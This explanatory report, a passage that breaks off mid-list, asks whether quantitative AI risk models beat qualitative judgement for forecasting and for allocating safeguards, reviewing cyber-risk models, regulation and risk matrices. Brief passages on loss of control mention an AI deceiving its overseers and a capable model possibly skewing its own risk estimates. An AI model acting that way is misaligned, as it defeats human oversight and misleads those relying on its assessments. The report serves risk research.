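# Do quantitative AI risk models predict better and direct safeguards better than qualitative assessment?

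## What is being compared, and how accuracy and allocation are measured

AI risk assessment means judging what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and which safeguards would reduce it. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models do this before releasing a new one, and laws in the European Union and California now require them to do some of it. They mostly assess severe, rare harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. Developers usually state their conclusions in words rather than numbers, for example that a risk is "low" or that a model gives attackers no "meaningful uplift". Uplift is the increase in an actor's success caused by access to the AI system.

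Some researchers want explicit models alongside verbal judgement, like those engineers build for nuclear reactors. Such a model would estimate how often a harm will happen, how large it will be and how much a given safeguard would reduce it. Whether these models predict better than verbal judgement is a separate question from whether they direct money and staff towards better safeguards. Nobody appears to have tested either question by comparing the two approaches directly on AI risks, so the evidence is indirect and easy to misread without knowing exactly what each study compared.

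### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much damage criminals will do to small companies next year with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

A *qualitative assessment* is a judgement of risk in words, without numerical probabilities. For example, an assessor might read the test results for the latest AI models, talk to security staff and conclude that the risk is "moderate", possibly with lengthy reasons.

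A *direct forecast* is a probability or quantity given for the final outcome without an explicit model. For example, an expert who has read the same material might put the chance of more than $150 million in damage at 20%. The expert may well have done some arithmetic, but the forecast is their overall judgement.

A *quantitative risk model* explicitly combines estimated frequencies, probabilities and harms into a numerical risk estimate. An analyst might estimate that there are 50 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $400,000 of damage per success. Multiplying these figures gives 200 successful attacks and $80 million of damage a year. If these figures are for criminals without AI, $80 million is the *baseline risk*. If the analyst then estimates that AI raises attempts to 300 per group and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes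 $180 million, and the uplift is $100 million a year. The research organisation SaferAI's models have roughly this form, but use probability distributions instead of single figures.

Some estimates fall between quantitative and qualitative. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls an estimate semi-quantitative when it attaches numbers to otherwise qualitative grades, and cites the United Kingdom's National Risk Register as an example. Readers can mistake these numbers for measurements. A grade of "4" works as a coarse forecast if it stands for a declared range of probabilities, but if it only means "worse than 3", it is a verbal rating written as a number.

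### "Quantitative" covers three separate ingredients

A quantitative risk model differs from a qualitative assessment in three ways. It produces numerical estimates, splits the question into parts that people estimate separately (*decomposition*), and combines those parts with a formula instead of an assessor's judgement. Each of these features can appear without the others.

The direct forecast has only numbers. Decomposition without numbers is also common, as when an analyst draws the steps that lead from an AI model to an attack without assigning a probability to any of them. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an engineering method, has a formula but need not have probabilities, since it combines grades for severity, likelihood and ease of detection into a "risk priority number". An expert can also estimate every step of an attack in percentages and then choose an overall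 probability by feel.

This matters because each ingredient can help or hurt by itself. The formula, for example, can give a wrong answer even when every estimate is right. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each. If the steps are independent, multiplication gives about a 3% chance of completing all five. But if a single underlying skill decides every step, so that whoever passes the first passes the rest, the true figure is 50%, sixteen times higher. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Accounting for such correlations requires many more estimates, since five parameters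 have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five.

An experiment in which people forecast better with percentages than with words supports stating numbers, but it doesn't show that multiplying them helps. A study in which a formula beats expert judgement may have used simple ratings as the formula's inputs. If breaking a question into parts improves people's answers, qualitative assessors can do that too, without stating probabilities.

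Touzet and colleagues, who advocate quantification, argue that numbers make scenarios easier to compare, help locate the steps where AI adds most to the danger, let analysts attach a confidence level, and can be checked against incident data and corrected. They add that none of this means quantitative techniques "are more accurate than non-quantitative ones", and they warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight because they look precise. Their case is mainly that numbers help people make decisions and that estimates can be improved over time.

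### How developers judge risk now

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which findings about a model would trigger stronger safeguards or stop a release. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, distinguishes two kinds of trigger. A capability threshold is a model capability that could pose an unacceptable risk if unmitigated. A risk threshold is an unacceptable level of risk expressed in quantitative terms, such as a likelihood of harm. Capability thresholds are much more common, according to the Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes capabilities as an "indirect proxy for risk".

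These thresholds are stated in words. OpenAI has set one at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes and identifies threat scenarios that could produce them. A model meets the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to carrying out one of those scenarios. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' practices, describes a three-tier framework under which the developer may release a model that provides no "significant uplift" but must withhold one that does.

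The words "meaningful", "substantially" and "significant" are imprecise. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at one dangerous task from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and at another from 300 in 1,000 to 320 in 1,000. The first change triples the success rate but adds two successes per thousand attempts, while the second raises the rate by only about 7% but adds twenty. Either could count as more significant, depending on whether the reader compares ratios or differences. Neither figure includes how many people will try or how much harm a success would do.

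*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* graded the published frameworks, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. In the developers' defense, an evaluator can check a capability threshold, for example by testing whether a model solves a set of virology problems. A laboratory cannot observe the annual probability of an attack, so applying a numerical risk threshold would first require a trustworthy risk model.

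### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. In that Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats modelling a risk and estimating it as separate tasks. Under Measure 3.3, companies that sign the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and build on scenarios they have already developed. The glossary describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but does not specify a method. It defines modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, which is a form of decomposition and does not require numbers. Touzet and colleagues use "risk modeling" to mean pathways together with estimates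 of likelihood and harm, so people who agree that developers should model risks may mean different things.

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples include a single word ("moderate"), a grid entry that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a percentage range alongside a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply without giving a numerical probability. Under Measure 4.1, signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable using measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and may also use risk estimates.

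Two less prominent provisions go further. Developers must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties in their assessments, for example the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". They must also estimate, as a time range or a probability distribution, when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. Someone could later check this forecast. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the Code's demands for modelling and estimation a major advance on what companies do now. That seems fair, although the Code allows an estimate to consist of a single adjective.

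California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, and they must summarise their assessments when they release a model. The statute prescribes no assessment method. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but later events could hardly contradict a company that calls a risk "low".

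Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art AI risk modelling, so each developer currently decides how much of its assessment to quantify.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters' accuracy has two main components. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The *Brier score* reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

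Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three analysts forecast which of ten companies will suffer a serious breach within a year, and three companies do.

| Analyst | Forecasts for the three breached companies | Forecasts for the seven others | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% each | 30% each | 0.21 |
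| Ben | 60% each | 60% for two, 0% for five | 0.12 |
| Carla | 10% each | 1% each | 0.24 |

Ana's score comes from three errors of 0.7 and seven of 0.3, which gives (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gave every company the same probability. Ben is also calibrated, since three of his five 60% companies had a breach and none of his 0% companies did. He also separates the companies fairly well, so he scores best. Carla has perfect discrimination, because she gave every breached company a higher probability than every safe one. But her forecasts add up to 0.37 expected breaches when there were three, and this poor calibration leaves her with a worse score than Ana. In practice, ten cases would be far too few to judge anybody's calibration.

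The Brier score also encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *b* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *b*, so exaggeration and false caution both increase it. Risk models often produce a range of damage instead of a yes-or-no probability. A reviewer can check whether the model's 90% ranges contain the true figure about 90% of the time, or turn the estimate into a yes-or-no question, such as whether damage will exceed $150 million.

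The word "unlikely" can't be scored without a number. Suppose an assessor called a breach unlikely and it happened. The penalty is 0.90 if the word meant 5% and 0.49 if it meant 30%. A reviewer who picks the number afterwards is partly scoring their own interpretation. The assessor therefore has to set the number in advance, which makes the assessment a coarse forecast.

With enough cases, a reviewer can partly test verbal ratings by checking whether the events an assessor called "likely" happened more often than those called "unlikely". This tests discrimination without converting the words into numbers, but it does not test calibration. "Meaningful uplift" is harder to test because it describes an AI model's effect on people's abilities rather than an event that will or will not occur.

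### What good allocation means

*Allocation* is the division of limited money, staff or time among safeguards. Judging it requires the *expected loss*, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all possible harms. The best allocation is the set of safeguards that reduces expected loss the most for a given budget. Safeguards have to be compared as sets because they overlap. For example, two filters that catch the same attacks are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

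An accurate forecast is neither necessary nor sufficient for directing safeguards well. Suppose attackers get into companies through deceptive emails, which cause an expected loss of $80 million a year, and through unpatched software, which causes $20 million. A $5 million budget is enough to halve one of these losses. Halving the email losses saves $40 million and halving the software losses saves $10 million, so the money should go to email.

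One risk model estimates the losses at $8 million and $2 million. Both figures are ten times too low, but they still rank the safeguards correctly. Another model estimates $20 million and $80 million. Its total of $100 million is exactly right, but using it would put the money in the wrong place, at a cost of $30 million a year. A forecast of the $100 million total alone would be equally accurate and would give no guidance about where to spend. An experienced security officer who says that email is "much the bigger problem" gets the allocation right without any numbers.

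Carla's forecasts show the same pattern. She had the worst Brier score of the three forecasters, but her list was the best guide for anyone with the budget to protect three companies.

Jackson and colleagues point out that two AI risk models may differ widely on annual damage and still agree on which interventions are worth most. Their workshop paper treats this agreement as a good sign, but it is a weaker one than it looks, because two models that omit the same route of attack will agree on the same wrong order. The ranking is also reliable only if the model is off by a similar factor everywhere. If the model in the example understates email losses tenfold but software losses only twofold, its estimates become $8 million and $10 million, and the ranking flips. Such uneven errors are quite likely in AI, where analysts have records of many cyberattacks but almost no cases of AI-assisted biological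 attack.

A correct ranking also does not settle how much to spend in total. The model that is ten times too low puts the value of the email safeguard at $4 million a year. If the safeguard were priced at $5 million, a buyer relying on that estimate would reject it, even though it really saves $40 million in its first year. The same error would let a dangerous AI model pass under a numerical risk threshold. Decisions like these depend on the absolute size of the estimate and on calibration.

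Expected loss is a disputable measure because it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more to avoid the possible $10 billion loss, especially if the harm is irreversible. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. Minimising expected loss then guides only the choice among options that meet those guarantees.

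Allocation is also harder to check than accuracy. Researchers can check a forecast against what later happens, but a company that spends its budget on email security never sees the losses it would have had if it had spent the money on software instead. To learn which choice was better, researchers need a comparison group that chose differently, or an artificial setting where they know the true losses in advance.

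## The quantitative AI risk models built so far

SaferAI has built the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk. They cover cyberattacks, because criminals already use AI there and past incidents give analysts some data to start from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. SaferAI expects the method to work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control too, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. It does not claim that the method works for more diffuse harms such as job losses.

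### Six steps from a scenario to a damage estimate

The team first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. It graded attackers on a scale devised by the research institute RAND that runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable state agencies). With advice from four cybersecurity experts, the team cut hundreds of possible combinations to nine, keeping attacks that were realistic, distinct, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. The nine include amateur phishing, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and state espionage.

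The second step breaks each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The team then splits the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network. The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. The team multiplies the probabilities when the attacker has to succeed at every tactic. If either of two techniques with success rates *a* and *b* is enough, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For example, if phishing works 15% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 6% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in about 20% of the time.

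In the third step, the team estimates the baseline risk using data from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Much of the data is two or three years old, so the team treats it as describing a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. An outside expert reviews each model. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot planted errors, not that the other nine figures were right.

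In the fourth step, the team picks indicators of AI capability. It considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranks each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and describes an AI system's capability by the hardest task it can solve. This simplifies matters, because different systems fail on different tasks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

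The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. The experts estimate each factor again, this time assuming that attackers have an AI system of a given capability. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to break into a small company's network if the group had an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty.

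The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from the ranges that one expert gave, combines the values into a figure for annual damage, and repeats this many times across all the experts. An analyst can use the resulting distribution to make statements such as "there is a 90% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". The spread of the distribution represents the experts' uncertainty about damage in an average year, not how much damage varies from year to year.

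### A simplified example

The table shows the core of such a model, with invented numbers and without the uncertainty ranges. In this example, criminals attack small companies with ransomware. They have to enter the network, gain administrator rights (privilege escalation), spread to other machines (lateral movement) and encrypt the files. Each probability applies to attackers who have completed the earlier steps.

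| Factor (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Initial access | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Privilege escalation | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Lateral movement | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Encryption | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Success per attempt (product of the four steps) | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 |
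| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $180 million | 4.5 |

With AI, the groups' attempts rise from 4,000 to 6,000 a year and their successes from 80 to 360. The uplift is $140 million a year.

SaferAI calculates how much each factor contributes to such an increase with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. The logarithm of 3 is 73% of the logarithm of 4.5, so the higher success rate accounts for 73% of the uplift here, the extra groups for 15% and the extra attempts for 12%. Within the success rate, the same calculation attributes 80% of the gain to privilege escalation and 20% to initial access.

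Another calculation identifies bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers most often fail. It divides the logarithm of each step's success probability by the sum of the logarithms for all steps. In the example, privilege escalation makes up 35% of the difficulty without AI and lateral movement 18%. With AI, privilege escalation falls to 18% and lateral movement rises to 25%, so lateral movement becomes the bigger obstacle even though it is no harder than before.

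### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in its elicitation, and nine agreed. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by OC3 groups, which are in the middle of RAND's scale. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. An estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and answered again. SaferAI estimates that one scenario takes eight weeks and costs about $10,000.

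The team could not measure the experts' accuracy because no one knows the true values. Instead, it checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier perhaps should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could still be far from the truth. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, seemingly without having looked at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

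For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They gave it five invented professional profiles and had it work through each benchmark task before estimating its effect on attackers. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

Human experts and experts simulated by the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, possibly because the five profiles were too similar.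 Sometimes they estimated less uplift from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, although they were told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

In another of SaferAI's tests, the language model's estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but not those of a second group. Agreement with humans is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since the humans may be wrong and do not always agree with each other. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, raise a further problem in their workshop paper. A language model that estimates how dangerous language models are is assessing the same technology it is built on, and a sufficiently capable system might skew the answers.

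### What the nine models found

With the AI systems available in late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was even higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The attack steps with the largest gains tended to be initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

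The seven-out-of-nine result is less informative than it sounds, because the team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where neither benchmark measures the relevant skill. That estimate is based mainly on a language model's plausible assessment that AI can write persuasive personalised emails and gather information about victims, and only slightly on the benchmark scores.

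In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But many baseline figures had a long upper tail, and the authors trace part of the drop to the language model often replacing these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. SaferAI's formula for the mean of a quantity is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage per attack runs from $0.1 million to $9.9 million and is most likely $0.5 million, which gives a mean of $2 million. If the estimator raises the most likely value to $0.6 million but gives a range of only $0.3 million to $1.5 million, the mean falls to $0.7 million. The model would then show AI cutting the damage by about two thirds, even though the estimate was that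 AI makes a typical attack slightly worse.

SaferAI's most practical findings come from the scenario that the human experts estimated. Privilege escalation was a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement without AI, but a smaller one with late-2025 AI. Initial access was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases but mattered less once the hypothetical AI had mastered both benchmarks. Privilege escalation accounted for most of the rise in attackers' success with late-2025 AI, whereas the gains from the hypothetical AI were spread more evenly. SaferAI suggests that defenders could use such results to plan ahead.

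How much this helps depends on who is choosing the safeguards. A company defending its own network needs to know how much each dollar spent lowers each factor, and the nine models contain no estimates of that. In the invented example, the factors multiply, so halving attackers' success at either lateral movement or privilege escalation would halve the total, saving $90 million a year, even though AI made a great difference to one step and none to the other.

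The attribution is more useful to an AI developer. If the developer could stop its system from helping with privilege escalation, the probability of success at that step would return to 25%, the overall success rate would fall from 6% to 2.5%, and expected damage would drop from $180 million to $75 million. Stopping it from helping with lateral movement would not reduce expected damage. In practice, the reduction would also depend on whether the attackers could switch to another AI system.

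Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but think the results can support relative judgements, such as which risks to tackle first. Such judgements are safer for some comparisons than for others, because the simulated experts' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but far lower for quantities. Comparisons between attack steps involve only probabilities, so swapping one kind of expert for the other should not change them much. It could easily change a comparison between, say, the number of attackers and their success rate.

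### Independent factors, static defences and unlimited access

SaferAI asks experts for the probability that an attacker succeeds at each tactic given success at the one before, which partly allows for the possibility that one skill decides several steps of an attack. If the experts answer the question as asked, multiplying their probabilities is correct. But an expert who pictures an average attacker at every step, forgetting that weaker attackers have already dropped out, will give probabilities that are too low. The answers alone do not show whether the experts made this mistake.

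The four main factors have no such protection, because the models leave out most of the links between them. Murray and colleagues give the example that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if attacks succeeded more often. Leaving out a link can also distort the average result when the factors are uncertain. Suppose that attackers in the example make either 2,000 or 10,000 attempts a year and succeed in either 2% or 10% of them, with both values of each factor equally likely. The averages are 6,000 attempts and a 6% success rate. If the two factors are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is 360. If a high success rate always comes with a high number of attempts, the expected number is 520, the average of 40 and 1,000. The expected damage is then $260 million instead of $180 million, although the estimates for each factor are the same.

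SaferAI's researchers know of statistical methods for adding such correlations but left them out to avoid asking the experts for even more estimates. This is reasonable for a first version, because a badly estimated correlation could do more harm than a missing one. But leaving correlations out can make the total wrong, and better answers to the existing questions would not fix that error.

The models also hold defences constant while attackers improve, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. Constant defences are a doubtful assumption over a year or more, since defenders can use AI too and tend to spend more as their losses mount. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal copies, but now often only steals copies.

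A third assumption is that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system. The risk models leave out the developer's safeguards because users could still get around those of even the leading AI systems. The paper suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Without it, the risk models cannot estimate how much safeguards reduce risk, which is one of the main things regulators would want from such models.

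Assuming fixed defences and full access raises the estimates, while other simplifications lower them. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the formulas include only the routes to success that the team wrote down. Estimates of average damage also tend to miss rare, enormous losses, which the team recommends modelling separately. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The nine models also don't add up to a figure for total cyber risk, which somebody deciding whether to release an AI system would need.

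### A second group reuses the method

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts SaferAI's method to compare companies' safety thresholds. For each type of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, then adds up the differences. It also includes the missing factor for access, which equals 1 when anyone can use the AI system through a public interface, is lower when the developer vets its users, and can be higher when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

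By then one of SaferAI's two indicators, Cybench, had become too easy. The best AI systems solved about 55% of it in SaferAI's late-2025 setting and about 93% by July 2026, so Anterola and colleagues dropped it. They relied mainly on a simulated corporate network that an AI agent has to take over in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had done so. The simulation is closer to a real attack than a set of puzzles is, but success rates in a test network still don't measure how often criminals succeed against real companies.

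The team's main results depend heavily on its own assumptions. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The team chose the other main inputs itself "for illustration". With these inputs, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. The team acknowledges that the $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

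They propose that stronger safeguards should apply once an AI system's rate of completing the full network attack is reliably above zero. They say this rule "would stand even if the expected-harm figures were revised", so their main recommendation depends on the capability test rather than on those figures. The risk model helps to explain why the test matters and how effective safeguards would need to be.

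The team applied the same structure to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. It presents the exercise as a way to find out which evidence is missing. The conclusion is sensible, but it means the method has so far produced no usable threshold for one of the harms that developers worry about most.

### Other designs

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second approach, meant to determine whether an AI system has crossed a line that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but mostly uses them to multiply values along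 a chain of attack steps. The network in the threshold paper is meant to represent the influence of many variables on one another, with defensive measures as separate variables. The paper works through AI-assisted phishing as a case study and does not propose a definitive threshold.

This structure can represent the dependencies that SaferAI leaves out, but it needs many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable needs eight probabilities if it depends on three other yes-or-no variables, and 1,024 if it depends on ten. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they do not directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

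Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), gives up some precision to cover a wider range of hazards. Assessors search systematically for hazards across an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. Murray and colleagues describe the framework as semi-quantitative because assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving exact figures. To estimate likelihood, they multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. Bands convey more accurately how little anyone knows, but multiplying them widens the uncertainty. If an assessor can say only that each probability is between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

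Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have estimated risk by starting from hypothetical test results. Luca Righetti supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. Righetti and John Halstead have also assessed the risk of AI-enabled computer worms, programs that spread between machines on their own. Developers can use such estimates to judge in advance how much risk a test result would imply, which they can't do with a capability threshold alone.

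Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measure the cost of attacks instead of their probability. They draw on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. They define a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and measure how much AI lowers the cost of that step. SaferAI considers probabilities easier to define and to combine across different risks, but acknowledges that costs may give a simpler picture of uplift.

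Loss of control is much harder to model, because there is no record of past cases and no baseline without AI. Touzet and colleagues sketch a "bow-tie" diagram for it, without probabilities. The center of the diagram is the event in which humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The left side shows possible causes, such as an AI that deceives its overseers, and the barriers that might stop them. The right side shows the consequences and the measures that might limit them, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. SaferAI has said that its own work on loss of control will be more qualitative than its work on cyberattacks.

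### What the proponents claim, and what remains untested

SaferAI argues for quantifying risk mainly because of what people can do with a published estimate. Critics can look up the number they disagree with and propose another, whereas two people who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree. Evaluators can see which uncertain factor affects the result most and design tests for it. SaferAI often cites nuclear power, where early probability estimates drew heavy criticism but gave engineers something to improve.

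Murray and colleagues give one example of a prediction that events could prove wrong. According to one of their models, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each OC3 ransomware group should carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft, enough for security companies to notice. They admit that this test would be messy because AI capabilities and attackers' behaviour keep changing. Attacks might increase for other reasons, or better defences might hide the predicted increase.

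None of this is a claim of greater accuracy. When SaferAI released the models in December 2025, it said that it had not yet checked them against real incidents. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that AI risk modelling still had no established way to test predictions against outcomes. Such testing is difficult because the catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and sources on cybercrime give widely different figures for damage. The workshop participants proposed partial substitutes, such as checking whether a model ranks the important factors in the same order when different experts supply the inputs, although a model could pass this check and still be wrong.

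Other researchers have begun to build on the untested numbers. Anterola and colleagues took the probabilities for each attack step from SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies and used them for one group of attackers, labelling the result a placeholder. They chose that model partly because it was the only one with estimates from human experts.

SaferAI could test its model without waiting for a catastrophe by asking the same experts for a direct forecast of total annual damage and comparing it with what the model calculates from their separate answers. A large gap would show that the model misses something the experts take into account, or that the experts' overall judgement contradicts their own detailed views. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to do this but have lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. Until they do, any judgement about whether splitting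 the question improves the answer has to rely on evidence from other subjects.

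## What mathematics shows about risk ratings and priority lists

A *risk matrix* is a grid that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a priority level such as "low" or "high". Military safety standards, hospitals and highway builders use these grids, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI accepts a grid entry as a risk estimate. Because a matrix follows fixed rules, anyone can calculate how well its ratings agree with expected loss without waiting for accidents. Cox (2008) did this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical matrices can reliably order only a small share of pairs of risks, sometimes rate the smaller risk higher, and can do worse than chance.

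### Why a grid can put the smaller risk first

Suppose an assessor divides probability and severity into three bands each, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. Severity is a fraction of the worst possible loss, so expected loss is probability times severity.

| | Severity below 0.33 | Severity 0.33 to 0.67 | Severity above 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability above 0.67** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Probability 0.33 to 0.67** | Low | Medium (risk B) | Medium |
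| **Probability below 0.33** | Low | Low (risk A) | Low |

Risk A has a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.66, so its expected loss is 0.21. Risk B has a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.34, so its expected loss is 0.12. The matrix rates A low and B medium, even though A's expected loss is nearly twice B's, because A's probability and severity are both near the top of their bands and B's are near the bottom of theirs.

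Moving the cut-offs would fix this pair but create the same problem for other pairs. Risks with equal expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a lower probability must be offset by a higher severity. The cells' edges are vertical and horizontal, so they cannot follow that curve.

Cox therefore worked out how much order a matrix can still guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, goes through the argument, which starts from three modest requirements:

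- Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category ("weak consistency").
- A small increase in probability and severity must not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top one ("between-ness").
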